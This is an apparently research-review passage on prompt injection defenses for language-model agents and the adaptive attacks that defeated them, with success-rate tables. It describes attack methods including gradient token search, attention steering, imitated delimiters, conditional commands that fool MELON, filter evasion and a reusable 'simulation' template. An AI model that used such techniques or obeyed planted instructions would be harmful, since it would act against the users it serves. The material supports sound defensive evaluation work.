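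Automated attacks did better. One used a second language model to write injections and revise them after each failure. StruQ reduced its success rate from 97% to 9% of tasks. The other, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's weights to search for a string of tokens that makes the attacker's desired output more likely. Against StruQ, it still succeeded in 58% of tasks, down from 97%. Chen and colleagues, who published these figures, wrote that StruQ was not yet fully secure. They suspected that the training was too uniform, because it used injections unrelated to the task, while 68% of those written by the attacking model were closely related to the genuine instruction.

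A few months later, OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy, which extends the idea from two ranks to several. The developer's system message ranks highest, then the user's message, then the output of tools such as a web search. OpenAI trained models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict, and deployed the method in GPT-4o mini. This is less strict than StruQ, which trains the model never to follow instructions in the data.

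The results for GPT-4o mini depend heavily on the test. Chen and colleagues delivered an injection as the output of a dummy tool, the lowest-ranked type of input. A hand-written attack that aimed only to make the model print a set word succeeded in 1% of tasks. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested a variety of attacker tasks, such as detecting spam and answering multiple-choice questions, and scored how well the model did them on a scale from 0 to 1. With a fixed, hand-written attack, the model averaged 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks. It scored 0.71 and 0.73 when the user asked for the same kinds of task, so it did the attacker's tasks about as well as the user's.

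### SecAlign's training by preference

StruQ's training makes the right answer more likely, but that does little to make the attacker's answer unlikely. A model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens can write *V*ᴸ different answers of length *L*, and the probability gained by one of them can come from any of the rest. SecAlign therefore shows the model what to avoid as well. Each training example has three parts:

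- *x*, an input with a planted instruction, such as the request for a Python function with the dinosaur question in the data
- *y*⁺, the answer to the genuine instruction, which is the function
- *y*⁻, the answer to the planted one, which is that dinosaurs are extinct

Training minimizes this loss:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the same probability before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that Chen and colleagues set at 0.1. The loss falls when the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. Comparing with π₀ discourages the model from changing too much during training. Nobody has to write the bad answers, because each planted instruction comes from another example in the same training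 set, which already includes an answer to it.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the 208 tasks and reported the most successful of three automated attacks. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, it succeeded in 97% of tasks without a defense, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On Mistral 7B Instruct, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. Hand-written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign, and utility, as scored by a judge model, did not fall. Defenses that only add warnings or reminders to the prompt left the success rate of automated attacks above 40%. The separation explanation predicts this gain over prompting, and Chen and colleagues thought the gain hinted that secure language models might be possible.

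### Attackers with the model's weights

Two teams retested StruQ and SecAlign in 2025. Both had access to the defended models' weights, as the original studies had also assumed an attacker would. Someone attacking a commercial product would usually not have that access.

Jia and colleagues used varied tasks for the user and the attacker. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct on the first of their two benchmarks. Utility is the score on the user's tasks without an attack, and the other columns show how well the model did the attacker's task.

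| Defense | Utility | Hand-written attack | GCG | GCG with imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The last column shows an adaptive attack that imitates the reserved tokens separating instructions from data. The filter deletes those tokens from the data, so Jia and colleagues replaced them with the ordinary tokens in the model's vocabulary that had the most similar embeddings. This raised the scores by about 0.2, but attacks often succeeded without it. On the second benchmark, SecAlign's score was already 0.72 under plain GCG and rose to 0.88 with the imitation tokens. The GCG results rest on only 50 cases from the first benchmark and 25 from the second.

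The original studies missed the loss of utility because they compared every model with the same older, weaker one. When Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with undefended Llama 3, the judge preferred SecAlign's answers in only 36% of cases and StruQ's in 22%.

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, kept the original task of printing a set word but built a better attack. They had found that the gradients GCG follows barely improved its search, so SecAlign did well against GCG partly because the attack was weak. Their attack, ASTRA, has three steps.

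1. It measures which of the model's attention heads, the units that decide how much weight each token receives, most affect the probability of the attacker's desired output. It drops the least sensitive 75%.
2. It searches for tokens to place around the planted command that make the remaining heads attend to the command and ignore everything else.
3. It hands the result to GCG as a starting point.

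The attacker in this test knew the entire prompt, including the trusted instructions, which Pandya and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. The table shows the share of 40 tasks in which each attack got past SecAlign. In each successive row, the attacker can freely choose more tokens.

| Tokens chosen by the attacker | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, ASTRA | Mistral 7B, GCG | Mistral 7B, ASTRA |
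|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

StruQ did worse. GCG bypassed it in 28 of the 40 tasks on Mistral and 23 on Llama 3. ASTRA then succeeded in 10 of the remaining tasks on Mistral and 8 on Llama 3.

Fifteen extra tokens raised ASTRA's success rate on Llama 3 from 20% to 72.5%, and an email or web page has room for thousands. Pandya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how a defense holds up as the attacker's token budget grows, not just at one length. Later results from the same team weaken the objection that the attacker must know the prompt. The attack succeeded up to 85–95% of the time on unseen prompts, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

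These findings support the evaluation explanation's claim that weak tests made SecAlign look safer than it was. That explanation fits StruQ less well. The StruQ paper had already reported that GCG beat the defense in more than half the tasks, so researchers knew about the failure and still needed a better defense.

### Meta SecAlign and the ignored last instruction

SecAlign's developers found that it also made a larger model much less useful as an agent. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) reports that no AgentDojo attack succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B with the defense, but the model completed only 6.2% of user tasks, compared with 59.8% without it.

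This happened because SecAlign's training had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, whoever wrote it. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was the user's request. When a user asked the agent to read a file of notices from their landlord and adjust a rent payment, the model returned an empty answer.

Meta SecAlign makes two changes. Nearly half of the planted instructions now come before the data and the rest after it, so the model can no longer identify them by position. The model also writes its own training answers before training. Its answer to the clean task is the good example, and its answer to the planted instruction alone is the bad one. This keeps training from also pushing the model towards another model's style. When both versions used self-written answers, varying the position raised AgentDojo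 utility from 15.5% to 84.5%.

The new version performed well on fixed attacks. The attack success rate per AgentDojo scenario fell from 14.7% without a defense to 1.9%, and no utility measure dropped by more than 2.7 percentage points. AgentDojo utility rose well above the undefended model's 59.8%, but Chen and colleagues found no such rise in other models and could not fully explain it. A 2026 revision added a newer model, Qwen3.6 27B, whose attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 26.7% to 2.2% while its utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6%. SecAlign's losses were therefore mostly due to its training recipe, and a model can keep instructions and data apart without losing much utility.

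After training, the model also correctly rephrased sentences written as commands, without carrying them out, 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%. A model that had only learned to avoid anything resembling an instruction could not have done this.

Against GCG, however, Meta SecAlign improved only slightly on SecAlign. The attack succeeded in 98.1% of tasks on undefended Llama 3.3 70B, 53.8% with SecAlign and 47.1% with Meta SecAlign. Attacks in the October 2025 retest of twelve defenses got past Meta SecAlign 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues write that prompt injection is not solved.

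### ASIDE's mark on every data token

StruQ and SecAlign mark where the data begins, and the model has to carry that information forward to every later word. *ASIDE* marks each word separately. The application labels every piece of text as instruction or data based on its source. An email program, for example, would label the user's request as an instruction and all emails as data.

Before the first layer, the network rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). Suppose the embedding of "dinosaurs" begins (2, 5, 1, 3) in an instruction. In an email supplied as data, the embedding of the same word begins (−5, 2, −3, 1). An attacker can write anything in the email but cannot undo the rotation.

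An existing model has to be trained to work with rotated embeddings. The researchers trained six models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They gave versions without the rotation the same training, plus reserved tokens and a prompt identifying which parts were data. Because the training included no attacks, the comparison tests the effect of the boundary almost in isolation.

The rotation raised separation scores, which measure how well a model ignores stray instructions in data, by 12 to 44 percentage points. Utility mostly stayed about the same, although Mistral 7B became worse at answering such instructions even where it should. On hand-written attacks of the kind StruQ's developers had used, the average success rate per task fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. On a second set of attacks, which hid commands in emails, web pages and other texts, it fell from 14.7% to 4.9%.

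But the gains varied by model. On the StruQ-style tasks, the attack success rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B. StruQ's training had cut the rate for similar attacks to 2% or less. The models differed, so the comparison is rough, but marking the border between instructions and data, combined with training against attacks, seems to protect a model better than marking every token without that training. This fits poorly with a simple version of the separation explanation, in which adding the missing boundary should matter most.

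In the internal states of ASIDE's version of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy at the first layer, and more accurately than in the other versions at later layers. The model still followed many planted instructions, which suggests that the information about a token's source was present but did not always determine what the model did.

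When the researchers removed the rotation from planted instructions and changed nothing else, the model followed them almost twice as often. An earlier method, ISE, adds a learned set of numbers to each embedding to show its source. Classifiers could also read that mark perfectly at first, but in later layers their accuracy fell to roughly what it was for the ordinary model. On average, ISE hardly reduced the success of indirect attacks, which suggests that a mark at the input helps little if it fades before it can affect the model's response.

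### Why the trained boundaries fail

Narisetty and colleagues take the failures as support for the separation explanation. They argue that a model without a built-in boundary between instructions and data can only learn to ignore instructions in the data, and that no amount of training can guarantee it will always do so. They do not say that defenses based on such training always fail, and they recommend using them as one layer among several.

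Another possibility is that the training was too narrow. StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign all trained models on a few hand-written attack patterns. GCG takes more than half an hour per example, so Chen and colleagues considered it too slow for training. A model trained only against simple attacks could fail against optimized ones even if broader training would have protected it.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this second argument in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They reproduced the failure with attackers who could see what the agent did but not its weights. Defenses that looked strong on fixed attacks, including Meta SecAlign, let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks on a small set of difficult AgentDojo cases. Their method, RETA, trains an attacking model and rewards it for succeeding and for finding new kinds of injection.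 It then trains the agent on the resulting attacks and rewards the agent for reasoning about whether its next action serves the user's task.

Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded in less than 10% of cases against RETA, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on two small models. This suggests that wider training helps a lot. However, the attackers did not have the weights, so RETA has not been shown to withstand the kind of attack that defeated SecAlign. RETA also relies less than the earlier methods on a boundary between instructions and data. It checks whether an action fits the user's request, which would still make sense even if the source of every word were known.

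Meta SecAlign changed SecAlign's training by varying the position of the planted instructions. This removed a known shortcut and restored the agent's utility, but GCG's success rate fell by less than seven percentage points. The limited range of positions therefore explains why SecAlign made agents useless, but not why attackers could get past it. Other gaps in the training may matter more.

The results so far also fit the view that neural networks are fragile in general. StruQ and SecAlign ignored nearly all plain planted instructions but failed against optimized ones, and Jia and colleagues often succeeded without imitating the boundary at all. But a learned boundary is a weak test of what a real one could do, and ASIDE's rotation is closer to a real one. A more informative experiment would train a rotated model against varied attacks, then let attackers with access to its weights optimize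 against it. If the model held as the attackers' budgets grew, the missing boundary would look like the main cause. If it failed as SecAlign did, general fragility would be the better explanation.

If narrow training was the cause, wider training should keep success rates low even when a new attacker has more time and tokens. If the model still has no boundary between instructions and data, and has only learned a habit of keeping them apart, success rates should climb again under the same attack. Companies began much larger adversarial training in 2026, which is a harder test of this question than any academic group could afford.

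The companies behind the leading commercial models let developers pass outside text as tool output and train the models to give it less authority, as in the instruction hierarchy. Chen and colleagues note that the industry's other defenses are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check whether any of these models also marks data inside the network, as ASIDE does. The models' behavior suggests that they separate instructions from data only partly. When Chen and colleagues passed attacks as tool output, the attacks succeeded in 0.2% of AgentDojo scenarios with GPT-5 and 2.3% with Gemini 3 Pro. But when the planted text was only a harmless extra question in a passage the model was working on, GPT-5 answered it in 52.6% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 74.6%.

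## Twelve published defenses retested in October 2025

SecAlign looked sound until other researchers built an attack for it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed how common this was by testing twelve published defenses with attacks adapted to each. The fourteen researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, two universities and several smaller organizations. Some had worked on the defenses they were testing. Chawin Sitawarin had helped develop StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff had written a guide to prompt sandwiching.

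The twelve defenses were chosen to cover a wide range of techniques, from adding a few words to a prompt to retraining the model. They are not a random sample, so the results do not give a failure rate for defenses in general. Ten are meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules.

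Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, such as AgentDojo's tool filter. Attacks on such defenses would have been certain to fail in most of the study's scenarios. All twelve defenses they tested therefore depend on a model's judgment, and the separation explanation already predicts that determined attackers will get past defenses of that kind.

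### How the ten prompt injection defenses work

Two of the ten, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks text to show where it came from, for example with special delimiters, and tells the model which parts to follow. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model keeps following it. StruQ and Meta SecAlign instead retrain the model to ignore instructions in data.

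Four of the twelve defenses are filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. A filter is a separate model that checks the main model's input or output and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. Model Armor is proprietary, and the other three are small classifiers that their developers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks.

Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the outside text. If the model fails, the text has probably interfered, and the system rejects it. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize what the tools returned. Summarizing doesn't require a tool call such as sending an email, so if both runs make the same call, MELON concludes that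 the outside text caused it.

### Four kinds of attacker

Every attack repeated the same four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Score them by running them against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the candidates, or the attacker itself, and start again.

The gradient attacker was GCG, the token search that had also beaten StruQ. It needs the model's weights. Nasr and colleagues used it only on RPO because they consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable.

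The reinforcement learning attacker was a language model without safety training that was given the methods section of the paper describing the defense. It ran 32 separate sessions for each case. In each session, it wrote a text, received the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. Training then adjusted its weights towards whatever had worked.

The search attacker kept a varied pool of candidate texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote them using earlier results, and a critic model scored each new version from 1 to 10. The attacker could query the defended agent up to 800 times in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

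The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges had a user task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. Participants wrote a text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised the text. Nobody told them whether a defense was in place.

### What the attacks achieved

The table gives results for the seven defenses that were added to an ordinary model and tested against the search attacker. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, and the static attack is AgentDojo's standard template.

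| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
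| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues report that spotlighting and sandwiching let through as little as 1% of static attacks and more than 95% of adaptive ones. The contrast is real, but the 1% somewhat overstates how well these defenses worked against static attacks. It comes from spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, which let through only 5% of static attacks without spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting lowered the static rate only from 30% to 28%, so static attacks were enough to show that it did little there.

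Static tests also cannot distinguish a good defense from a useless one when the model already resists the attack. GPT-5 Mini completely resisted the standard template without a defense, so the attack success rate was also 0% with every defense added.

The adaptive results for GPT-5 Mini are also better for the defenses than the rest. Spotlighting and PIGuard reduced the search attacker's success rate from 75% to just under 50%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would close the gap, but they did not test this. Their expectation is plausible because they ran the search only once per scenario.

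Two filters, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard, also cut Gemini's utility from 74% to 39%, and attacks still got through. Many successful injections contained nothing that looked like an attack. One presented deleting a file as a routine step that company policy requires when someone reschedules a meeting. A filter strict enough to catch that would also block a lot of ordinary office email.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attacker beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without knowing it was there, because some texts happened to trigger the harmful action only in the normal run. An attacker with the MELON paper succeeded in 95%. It soon found that it could make the command conditional, so that the agent would ignore it in MELON's second run, which asks for a summary. MELON depended on attackers not knowing about the second run, but its developers had published the method.

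The reinforcement learning attacker made StruQ print the chosen word in every case, usually by imitating system-level instructions. At one stage of training, the attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which reflected language models' tendency to echo text more than any weakness in StruQ. Because automatic scores can easily mislead in this way, Nasr and colleagues checked successful attacks by hand.

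Against Data Sentinel, the same attacker tried to make the target detect spam when it had been asked to judge a text's sentiment, and the reverse. The target did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. Data Sentinel's developers had tested it against GCG and some hand-written adaptive attacks, and it had missed almost none, but those attacks were too weak to reveal this failure.

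The two jailbreak defenses did no better. RPO searches for protective text to add to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers trains the model on harmful examples. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against RPO in 98% of cases and against Circuit Breakers in 100%. Because jailbreaks come from the user, a boundary between instructions and data would not have stopped these attacks. Their success fits the view that neural networks are fragile in general.

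Human participants beat every challenge in the competition. On 29 scenarios that the search attacker also tried, the search succeeded in 69%, the best individual participant in 75%, and the participants as a group in 100%. The comparison favors the group because hundreds of people could attempt a scenario that the search attempted only once.

Most individual attempts failed, however, and some defenses made success rarer. In the MELON scenario, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode succeeded without the defense, and 0.4% succeeded with it. In the spotlighting scenario, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with the defense. Different people attempted different challenges, so the rise does not show that spotlighting made the model weaker. MELON's effect is larger and probably real, and it would matter against an attacker who gets only a few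 tries.

### Earlier warnings

Seven months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had bypassed eight defenses, including prompt sandwiching and the same Protect AI detector (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, 2025). They tested two small models on 100 cases and assumed the attacker had full access to the model weights. On the weaker model, attacks not tailored to the defenses succeeded in 56% of cases without a defense and in as few as 12% with one. Adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half the cases against every defense, on both models.

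Each attack targeted the way a particular defense worked. One defense paraphrased outside text to scramble the odd strings of tokens that GCG produces. Zhan and colleagues used one string to make the agent follow the injected instructions and a second to make the paraphrasing model copy the first unchanged. Against the Protect AI detector, they optimized a single string to both control the agent and evade detection. The detector had flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the new ones on one model and 10% on the other.

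The US government had also warned about weak tests. CAISI's *Technical Blog*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covered agent hijacking, the center's term for indirect prompt injection. According to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, the government's testers found that repeating attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. A model does not respond the same way every time, so an attacker can gain a lot by trying again, and a benchmark that runs each attack once doesn't measure that gain.

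Image classification researchers had learned this lesson years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses from a leading conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. These defenses looked strong because standard attacks follow gradients and so failed, but adaptive attacks, designed to get around the obstacle, succeeded. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) then set out principles for rigorous testing. By 2020 adaptive attacks were the accepted standard, yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramer, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 more defenses whose developers had tried to use them.

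The people who built defenses for language models knew this history, so ignorance is a poor explanation for what went wrong. David Wagner, who worked on the 2018 paper, later helped develop StruQ and SecAlign, whose papers both included tests against GCG.

Nasr and colleagues offer a better explanation for why many teams tested their defenses against lists of old attacks. In image classification, a program can find adversarial examples with little compute and faster than any person could. Researchers expected the same of language models, but automated attacks on text turned out to be slow, compute-intensive and often worse than skilled people. GCG, for example, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find one string of 20 tokens. Without an efficient and reliable automated attack, many teams reused old ones.

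### Objections to the retest

One objection is that real attackers have limited resources. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how much computation it takes to break. Cryptography also relies on attackers having limited computing power, but breaking it would take more than any current technology can deliver. A defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors offers no comparable protection.

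Their own figures weaken the objection further. Where the search succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 46 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defense. Anyone with an account could make that many attempts on their own copy of a commercial agent before sending the result to a victim. However, they would usually get less feedback than the search did, since it also received the filters' confidence scores.

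Attackers also rarely have a model's weights. This limits Zhan and colleagues' findings but barely affects the later study's, since only its gradient attack on RPO needed the weights. The reinforcement learning attacker used the probabilities that some models gave to the desired output, which many companies do not reveal. The search and the human participants did not need these probabilities.

The strongest practical objection is that developers combine defenses, whereas the study attacked each one in isolation. Nasr and colleagues say their attacks also got past several filters at once. Their evidence is clearer for pairs, because they also tested every added defense on Meta SecAlign. The search succeeded in 96% of scenarios against Meta SecAlign alone, 84% with MELON added, 82% with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard. A second layer helped somewhat, but even with PIGuard the search succeeded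 in most scenarios, and utility fell from 73% to 38%.

### A public competition on leading models

The twelve defenses were mostly academic methods or additions to a model, while the companies behind the leading models also train them to resist injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public test of the result of that training, a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the British and American governments. In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The participants had no access to the models' weights, and the organizers hid the models' names.

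A successful attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent email. The attacker's message must make the agent mark a notice about a contract deadline as read, leave it out of the summary and give no sign that anything is wrong.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For an attacker with time, the share of scenarios that someone eventually broke matters more. Attackers broke 13 of 37 scenarios for Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

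Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 500 attempts would succeed about 92% of the time (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). The real chances varied widely between scenarios, since no attack on that model succeeded in 24 of them.

These rates overstate the danger in one respect, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most of the models also ran with their thinking mode switched off. When the organizers replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked against the version that reasons before acting and 35% against the other version.

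The differences between models are evidence that training matters. Capability predicted resistance only weakly, and Dziemian and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to model families and how companies train them. Newer training also helped, as the replayed attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

But attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the best model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while attacks on the weakest models almost never worked on Opus. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues think it exploits something models share because of how companies train them to follow instructions. They call for defenses that limit what agents can do, in addition to further training.

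In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, staff at CAISI, the government center, use the same data to argue that security tests have to keep changing, because models become resistant to known attacks while real attackers keep finding new ones.

### Testing practice in 2026

Researchers who compare defenses did change their methods. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier test sets, including AgentDojo, that came with only static attacks. It includes an adaptive attacker that first rewrites an injection in ten styles, then makes it subtler if the defense detects it or more commanding if the model ignores it. Against PISanitizer, a defense that removes suspected injections, two static attacks had average success rates of 4% and 11%, compared with 86% for the adaptive attack.

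Repeated attempts also succeeded far more often than single attempts against leading models. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had three language models attack three others in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time with up to 15 rounds of revision. The three attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one did alone, so a test with a single attacker can miss more than half of the weaknesses.

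He et al. tested seven published defenses, six from the October 2025 retest's AgentDojo experiments plus Data Sentinel. For each defense, they compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive attack. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the static one. They measured the static rates on 420 cases but the adaptive rates on only 40, which they picked because the model was vulnerable on them. Some of the difference may therefore come from cases that were easier to attack rather than from better attacks.

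A developer can still make a defense look strong in an adaptive test by choosing a weak attacker. In Geng and colleagues' tests, 21% of adaptive attacks got past the training method behind Meta SecAlign, while the October 2025 search attack succeeded against Meta SecAlign itself in 96% of scenarios. The tasks and models differed, but Geng and colleagues also used a model with only 4 billion parameters to write the attacks, while the October 2025 team used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

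Defense developers differ in the kinds of attack they address. RETA's developers tested it against adaptive attacks, but *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) made claims only about static attacks, a year after the retest. Its method trains a model to respond to text containing an injection as it would to the same text without one. On AgentDojo, the method reduced the success rate of static attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%, while utility fell by one percentage point. Meta SecAlign's figures were similar before the retest.

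Dhouib and colleagues treat an attacker who can adapt to a particular model as "a distinct question" from the one they studied. They tried an automated adaptive attack, but it never succeeded against most of the models and defenses, so it had no successes to learn from. They don't count this as evidence of robustness, and they call resistance to such attackers an open question. That is more candid than earlier years' claims of near-zero attack success. It also shows that a team that wants a strong adaptive test may still not have one that works.

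### Whether better tests would have produced a fix

The evaluation explanation also assumes that honest tests would have led researchers to better defenses. The closest thing to a test of that assumption is image classification, where researchers had made adaptive testing standard by 2020 and still have no complete defense. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that this kind of research on language models is making no progress, says progress was slow even on toy problems such as tiny changes to an image. It blames poor evaluation for part of the delay, but argues that the problems with language models are harder to define and solve, which better tests would not change.

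Rigorous tests helped show which methods deserved more work. According to Nasr and colleagues, training an image classifier on a fixed set of attacks fails, but it becomes meaningfully robust, at least against attacks of the same kind, if a program keeps optimizing the attacks as the classifier learns. RETA applies a similar idea to prompt injection. If researchers had given up static tests in 2023, they might have spent less time on filters and prompt wording and reached this sort of training earlier. That would have lowered attack success rates sooner, which would have been useful but not a complete fix.

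StruQ's history supports the same conclusion. Its developers knew that GCG defeated it, and some of them later built SecAlign, a better defense that also failed.

Some attacks would remain even with excellent training. Geng and colleagues planted false facts in documents that a model was using to answer questions, with no instruction for a defense to detect. This misled an undefended model in 81% of cases. With seven of the eight defenses they tested, the rate was still between 44% and 82%. The eighth stopped nearly all the attacks but left the model unable to answer any question, even from clean documents.

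Nasr and colleagues note that an evaluation can show that a defense is broken but not that it is sound. A fix as dependable as parameterized queries would have to come from the design of the system. Better tests of the twelve defenses could only have shown sooner that none of them was that dependable.

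## CaMeL: enforcing the separation outside the model

Every defense in the October 2025 retest depended on a model's judgment. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, works outside the model. It supplies the boundary that models lack, but makes agents slower and less useful. Its developers first tested it against static attacks, as the developers of many broken defenses had done. Five of CaMeL's ten authors also worked on the retest, so they knew how misleading such tests can be.

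### Willison's two-model design

CaMeL builds on an idea from April 2023. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the parts work together like this:

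1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller stores the text under a name, such as VAR1, and tells the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains a command to delete the user's mail, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything. It can still write a misleading summary, for example one that persuades the user to paste private data into a website. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is hard to build and unpleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

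The CaMeL paper identifies another weakness. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model then follows the right steps with the wrong address and sends the document to the attacker.

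### One request, with and without an attack

CaMeL keeps both models but replaces the controller with an interpreter, a program that runs code line by line and can check each action. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

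1. The privileged model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with the reminder's subject and text already filled in.
2. The interpreter runs the first line, which fetches the email, and tags the email with its source and the people allowed to read it.
3. The next line has the quarantined model find Bob's address in the email. The program accepts only an answer in the form of an email address, and the address inherits the email's tags.
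4. The last line sends the reminder. Before running it, the interpreter consults a policy, a short function that inspects the action and the tags on its inputs. If the user trusts the recipient, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user to approve it.

Now suppose a stranger wrote the email and hid a command in it to forward the whole inbox. The quarantined model may try to follow the command, but it has no tools, and the program has no line that forwards mail. The attacker's better option is to make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. That answer has the right form, so it reaches the program's last line. But its tags show it came from the email, the policy does not classify it as trusted, and nothing is sent unless the user approves. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models such systems mathematically, analyzes a similar attack. The planted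 text could not change the subject or body of the message, and the recipient's address kept its untrusted label.

This resembles a parameterized query, because the program is complete before any outside data arrives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls the resulting property control-flow integrity, meaning that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which steps the agent can take. Outside data can select a branch already in the program, but it cannot add one. The planning model never reads the attacker's text, so the inseparability theorem does not apply to this design.

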